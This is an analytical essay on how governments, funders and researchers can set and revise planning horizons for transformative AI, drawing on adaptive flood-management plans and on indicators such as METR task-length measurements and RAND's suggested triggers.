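Funders have less reason than some researchers to concentrate on the next two years. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note by MacAskill and Taylor published by their own institute, Forethought, suggests that well-informed researchers who can start immediately should favour early dates, while funders should favour dates closer to 2035. If transformative AI arrives soon, experienced people will be scarcer than money, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before then. With more time, a funder can pay for new organisations and train their staff. It might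 also be able to pay to run large numbers of AI systems that do safety research.

Models give different answers about how quickly a funder should spend. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from October 2022, concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. In the model behind *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with an aggressive forecast. Saving also carries risks unrelated to AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders that mattered most, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt less than three weeks later.

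A government has to prepare for both the early and later dates, because nobody else can make emergency laws or protect people who never thought about AI. In Ord's volcano example, a town that might face an eruption within a year needs an evacuation plan, since it has no time to build anything. It should also plan for a later eruption, because over ten years it could build earthworks to divert the lava. A government can similarly have its security testers plan for the next one or two years and its universities for the next 15. Ord thinks most governments still give far too little attention to the early possibility.

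### Dividing the work

A community can divide preparation for different dates among its members. Ord recommends that people specialise and that the community make sure somebody is working on each plausible period. Someone who can achieve a lot now should do so, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it just because AI might come first. Cotton-Barratt likewise prefers separate efforts for early and late arrivals to a single strategy for both.

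In his model, the best way to divide a community of 100 researchers between the ministry's two windows also depends on how many others will join the later effort.

| Researchers who will join the later effort | Of today's 100, prepare for early | Of today's 100, prepare for later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 75 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 75 | 25 |
| 300 | 100 | 0 |

In every row, the later effort ends up with three times as many people as the early one, including newcomers, because the later window is three times as likely. If many people will join later, most of today's researchers should prepare for the early date, even though it is less likely. The last row leaves out the work of recruiting and teaching newcomers, though. They won't join without it, so at least some of today's researchers should be doing it.

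People who specialize in early scenarios may also be useful if transformative AI comes late. MacAskill and Taylor point out in a Forethought note that direct work on early scenarios builds a research community that can turn to other problems afterwards. Some of the work for later scenarios also has to start early. A safety community in China will take years to develop, and a politician who might hold high office in 2040 needs support in junior posts now.

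A specialist who spends four years on a doctorate that AI makes pointless in the fifth will probably regret it, but Ord stresses that this doesn't make the decision wrong. He lists choosing the plan with the least regret, rather than the most expected impact, among the common mistakes about timelines. For a community, the greater danger is that everyone prepares for the same date. If all 100 researchers read the same argument for early dates and each independently decides to prepare for them, nobody will be left to train the next generation.

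Whether the early or the later period needs more people depends on what others are already doing. Ord thinks that professionals who work on AI risk already hedge strongly against an early arrival and may even be betting on it, but he isn't sure because the full range of their work is hard to see. Funders could make it easier to see by publishing the arrival date each grant assumes.

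## Which observations should make a planner change the horizon?

A planner should reconsider the horizon when an observation suggests that the current plan will stop working sooner than expected, or that its replacement will take longer to prepare. It helps to choose these observations in advance and set warning levels low enough to leave time to act. AI has already passed many of the levels at which governments should have started work on measures that take them a year or more.

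### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method of this kind and tests it on Dutch water management. The paper notes that a fixed plan, even one designed for many futures, tends to fail when the future differs from those its designers imagined. It advises planners to commit only to the first steps and to prepare several ways of continuing.

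The planner first defines success, for example as no floods and a water shortage at most once in ten years. The planner then works out the conditions under which each possible action would no longer meet that definition. Haasnoot and colleagues call these conditions the action's *tipping point*, and they call the date when the conditions are reached its *sell-by date*. The sell-by date varies between scenarios and only has to be roughly right, such as "in about 50 years, but possibly 40 or 60".

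The planner then works out which actions could follow each one and draws the possible sequences like a metro map, with a change of line at each tipping point. After choosing a few preferred routes, the planner decides what to monitor and which readings, called *triggers*, should start a change. The finished plan lists what to do now, what to prepare now to keep later routes open, and what can wait.

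In the Dutch case, existing policy looked adequate for about 30 years, and modest improvements would add about ten. The method also exposed a conflict between flood control and water storage. The Dutch could prevent flooding around the IJsselmeer, a large lake, by installing powerful pumps or by letting the lake rise with the sea. If they chose the pumps and kept the lake at its present level, they couldn't raise it to store extra fresh water. Someone planning only for floods could easily have given up this storage by accident.

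There is little proof that such plans turn out better than ordinary ones. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that a real test would take a long time and require running a competing plan in parallel.

### The Thames plan

London has used an adaptive plan for its flood defences since 2012. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the barrier that protects the city from storm tides will probably stop giving the required protection around 2070. The agency has seven options, including an upgrade and several designs for a new barrier. It must choose by 2040 to leave time for detailed design and construction.

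Engineers can also count closures to see when the barrier is nearing its limit. Brand and Haigh explain that if it closes more than about 50 times a year on average, there won't be enough time for maintenance. The barrier will have to close more often as the sea rises, but the agency can postpone the problem by raising the walls upstream, so that it can safely let higher tides through.

In the first full review, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for choosing an option from 2050 to 2040 to allow enough time for planning and approval, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The agency raised its estimate of planning time for the defences downstream of the barrier from five years to between 10 and 15. A planner may therefore need to act a decade earlier even if the danger is no closer.

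The Environment Agency has fixed the heights its walls must reach, and only the deadlines depend on how fast the sea rises. A ministry could plan for AI similarly, deciding which safeguards must be in place before AI reaches a given level of ability and revising the date as evidence comes in. It would have to revise much more often than the agency, which checks its indicators every five years and updates its plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double 15 times in the five years between checks.

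### What it costs to keep an option open

Until the Environment Agency chooses an option for the Thames, it needs rights to the land for every option, although demand for land in the estuary is very high and the agency will never build on much of it. Holding these rights lets the agency change its mind. Two options looked best in 2012, but the review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much closer.

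A ministry can estimate whether an option is worth its price. Suppose a safety institute costs €100 million and will produce benefits worth €180 million if AGI arrives after 2035, but nothing if it arrives sooner. The ministry thinks each case is equally likely. The expected value of building now is 0.5 × 180 − 100 = −€10 million, so the ministry shouldn't build.

Alternatively, the ministry could spend €10 million on a site, a draft law and an agreement with a university, and then decide in 2029 whether to build. If it knew by then which case was true, it would build only if AGI was coming late. The expected value would be 0.5 × (180 − 100) − 10 = €30 million, ignoring any cost of the delay.

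The evidence in 2029 will probably be less clear than that. If it is right only 70% of the time, whichever case is true, the ministry will build half the time, and some of those institutes will be useless. The expected value falls to 0.5 × 0.7 × 180 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = €3 million. Below about 67% accuracy, the option costs more than it is worth. So a ministry that pays to keep its options open also needs sufficiently accurate indicators for deciding whether to build.

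### Indicators for AI

No single measurement shows how close transformative AI is, but several bear on the disputes that divide forecasters.

| Indicator | Recent value | Dispute it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | About 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80% (May 2026) | Whether current methods are enough | Tidy software tasks, few of which the best models still fail |
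| Pace of improvement at Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier pace (October 2026) | Whether AI speeds up AI research | One company, with much of the evidence secret |
| Research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided | 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours (October 2026) | Whether AI speeds up AI research | OpenAI's own estimate, for tasks its staff chose to hand over |
| Revenue | OpenAI about $50 billion a year (November 2026), Anthropic about $65 billion (September 2026) | How fast businesses adopt AI | The companies count sales differently |
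| Spending on computing power | Over $300 billion a year by four large companies (early 2026) | Whether larger investments still bring better models | Measures what goes in, not what comes out |
| Productivity and jobs | No large effect on national totals (October 2026) | How fast AI changes the economy | Responds late and has many other causes |

**Task length** is the most widely quoted of these and is becoming harder to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to estimate task length. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had a range of 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports that a later Anthropic model reached roughly 16 hours in May, at the upper edge of what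 METR could measure.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that there are no figures for 95% or 99% success, and that the tasks involve only software. These objections matter most to an employer who wants to leave AI unsupervised, and less to a ministry worried about hackers, who can retry an attack until it works.

**AI's share of AI research** would be more useful to know, but nobody has a good measure of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the 46% success rate was up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These results suggest that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than in METR's tests. Naam criticizes forecasts based on METR's graph for the same reason.

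Staff surveys are a poor basis for changing the horizon. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

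METR has instead tried comparing how much a person and an AI would each have to spend to achieve the same improvement. It then finds the budget at which the two are equally good value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The best of the six AI models tested was better value than people only up to a budget of about $3,300. The measure usefully includes the cost of experiments, but the test covered only one heavily optimised problem.

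**Revenue** is easier to count, but recent figures are mixed. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Axios reported in October that an earlier figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so a change of accounting method can be mistaken for a year's growth or a slump.

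**Spending on computing power** is one of the signals that Sarma and colleagues consider most robust, by which they mean that it is consistent, not that it predicts a date. A planner relying on it would have missed the most important change of 2026, Anthropic's acceleration, because that didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

**Productivity and employment** figures are the best guide to whether AI is changing people's lives, but they will be among the last to move.

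### Has AI met RAND's triggers?

In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make planners revise any scenario in which AGI is far away. One is that AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. The other is that AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

AI had probably not met the first trigger reliably by December 2026. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, and METR's figure in May was 16 hours at a 50% success rate. If that figure doubled every four months, it would reach 80 hours around February 2027. At an 80% success rate, the starting figure is 3.1 hours, which would reach 80 hours around the end of 2027 at the same pace. Sarma and colleagues don't specify a success rate, and choosing 80% instead of 50% delays the date by about ten months.

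AI may already have met the trigger if one impressive demonstration is enough, but a single success doesn't show how often such projects fail. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable versions of itself), recalls that Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours to build a workplace chat app, which might well take a human programmer several weeks.

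The second trigger also depends on how AI's share of research is measured. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate for one group of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the 50% threshold. If those tasks made up a third of all research work and AI did nothing else, it would be doing only about 15% of the research. A company could easily pass 50% by counting lines of code instead.

METR's findings suggest that AI hasn't met this trigger at Anthropic if "automated" means AI works without people. The company's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

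Neither trigger has clearly been met, but both are close enough that a planner who expects AGI in the 2040s should already be reviewing that assumption.

### A company's own line

Anthropic has also set a trigger, and its experience shows how hard it can be to tell when AI has reached one. The trigger is AI speeding up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Rodriguez explains, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the trigger. Three months later, METR estimated that the models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before.

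Whether 1.9 is close enough depends partly on how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI. The increase over the old pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that speed, two years of progress takes 14 months, just short of the threshold. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3. With the same 80% share, AI's own effect could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6.

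Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the line already, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

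Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's own reasons to doubt the measurement in both directions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks.

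METR's result also depended on access to unreleased models. It was higher than an earlier estimate of 1.7, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, because it included these newer models. A government that tests only products on sale will therefore notice an acceleration late.

Like Anthropic, other planners should aim to have their safeguards ready by the time they reach the threshold. If Anthropic had planned to start work on its safeguards only then, the research they were meant to protect might have advanced before they were finished.

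### What should a trigger start?

Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a major policy. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are difficult to define in advance, people dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could have foreseen. Sarma and colleagues instead recommend using indicators to organise regular assessment.

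A ministry that follows this advice could hold a review after every milestone and always decide to wait. It could reduce that risk by making cheap, reversible steps automatic and leaving expensive ones to judgement. For instance, when task length passes 80 hours, the testing team's budget might rise at once, and the minister might have 30 days to shorten the planning horizon or publish reasons for keeping it. Strict new rules for developers would still need a separate decision.

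Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security measures on what AI has been shown to do, even if nobody is selling that capability yet. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so governments need trusted access to models before release. Governments should also assess whether the capability matters outside the laboratory, since an attacker may lack the equipment or skill to use the model's advice.

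Labour policy can follow observed changes in employment, wages and productivity, as long as the programmes are ready to expand. Sarma and colleagues make an exception for research and training, which they think governments should fund steadily because stopping and restarting them with every new forecast wastes money.

METR's November report therefore gives a security ministry reason to shorten its horizon now. A labour ministry needn't start paying for mass retraining, but it should check how quickly it could start.

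### Dates already fixed in law and policy

Governments have also set dates that imply planning horizons, intentionally or not. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

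If AGI arrives around 2050, these dates are early, and governments will have time to correct their mistakes. But in their November 2026 update, the *AI 2027* forecasters all thought AI would probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers during 2027, unless somebody deliberately and substantially slowed development. If they are right, most of these measures will begin after AI reaches that point.

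The EU's high-risk duties mainly concern uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices, so starting them earlier would do little about research inside an AI company. The EU would need separate rules on unreleased models to cover that research. It would also need a way to deal with dangerous products in the months before the high-risk duties apply.

Illinois would need trained auditors and agreed access well before 2028. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks even though the company had invited it in. A pilot audit in 2027 would help. So would extra audits after a large jump in ability, because at Anthropic's recent pace, one year brings as much progress as two years used to. Auditors would also need to show regulators the evidence that companies keep from the public. When Anthropic redacted METR's report, METR could only disclose that there were redactions.

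A UN framework would need parts that take effect without ratification, because governments often take years to ratify a treaty. The countries with leading AI companies could first agree on a way to warn each other about serious incidents and negotiate the rest later.

Lawmakers could tie a duty to a condition as well as a date, so that it starts in December 2027 or six months after AI passes a stated test, whichever comes first. Companies would find such a law harder to plan for, and they would probably dispute the test result. But the law would no longer depend on a guess made years earlier about when transformative AI would arrive.

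### How often to review

A planner should review the horizon often enough to notice that AI has passed a trigger before the lead time runs out. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments are too infrequent if transformative abilities could appear in the late 2020s.

Suppose a ministry wants new safety rules in force before AI has a 50% chance of completing a month-long software project (160 working hours). The rules take a year to introduce, and the ministry reviews the evidence every three months. In the worst case, AI reaches the task length that triggers the rules the day after a review, so they take effect 15 months later. If task length doubles every four months, it grows 13.5-fold in that time. The ministry should therefore set its trigger at 160 ÷ 13.5, or about 12 hours.

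The table gives the trigger for other lead times and review intervals.

| Time needed to introduce the rules | Trigger with a review every three months | Trigger with a yearly review |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 34 hours | 7 hours |
| One year | 12 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Two years | 1.5 hours | 19 minutes |

By July 2026 the best models could often complete 12- to 24-hour tasks, so they had reached every trigger in the table except the 34-hour one. A ministry that needs two years and reviews once a year should have started when AI could do 19-minute tasks. By Lee's figures, that was before December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model reached 40 minutes.

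The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, which METR (2026) put at about 131 days for models released since 2023 and 196 days over its whole record. With the slower figure, the trigger for a one-year lead time and quarterly reviews rises from 12 hours to about 32. Measurement error matters just as much. The range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 covers nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the faster pace, so a ministry that waits for a precise measurement could use up all the time it had set aside.

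A quarterly review, with an extra one after a major surprise, seems reasonable for a government's AI policy. Most changes from week to week would be noise, and people already tend to change their forecasts too much. The ministry needn't reopen every commitment at each review. For example, it can revise its emergency plan every quarter and leave a doctoral programme alone for years.

Shortening the lead time often helps more than watching the indicators more closely. If parliament passed a law now letting the ministry introduce the rules within six months instead of two years, the trigger with quarterly reviews would rise from 1.5 hours to 34 hours. The ministry would have 18 more months to learn whether it needed the rules.
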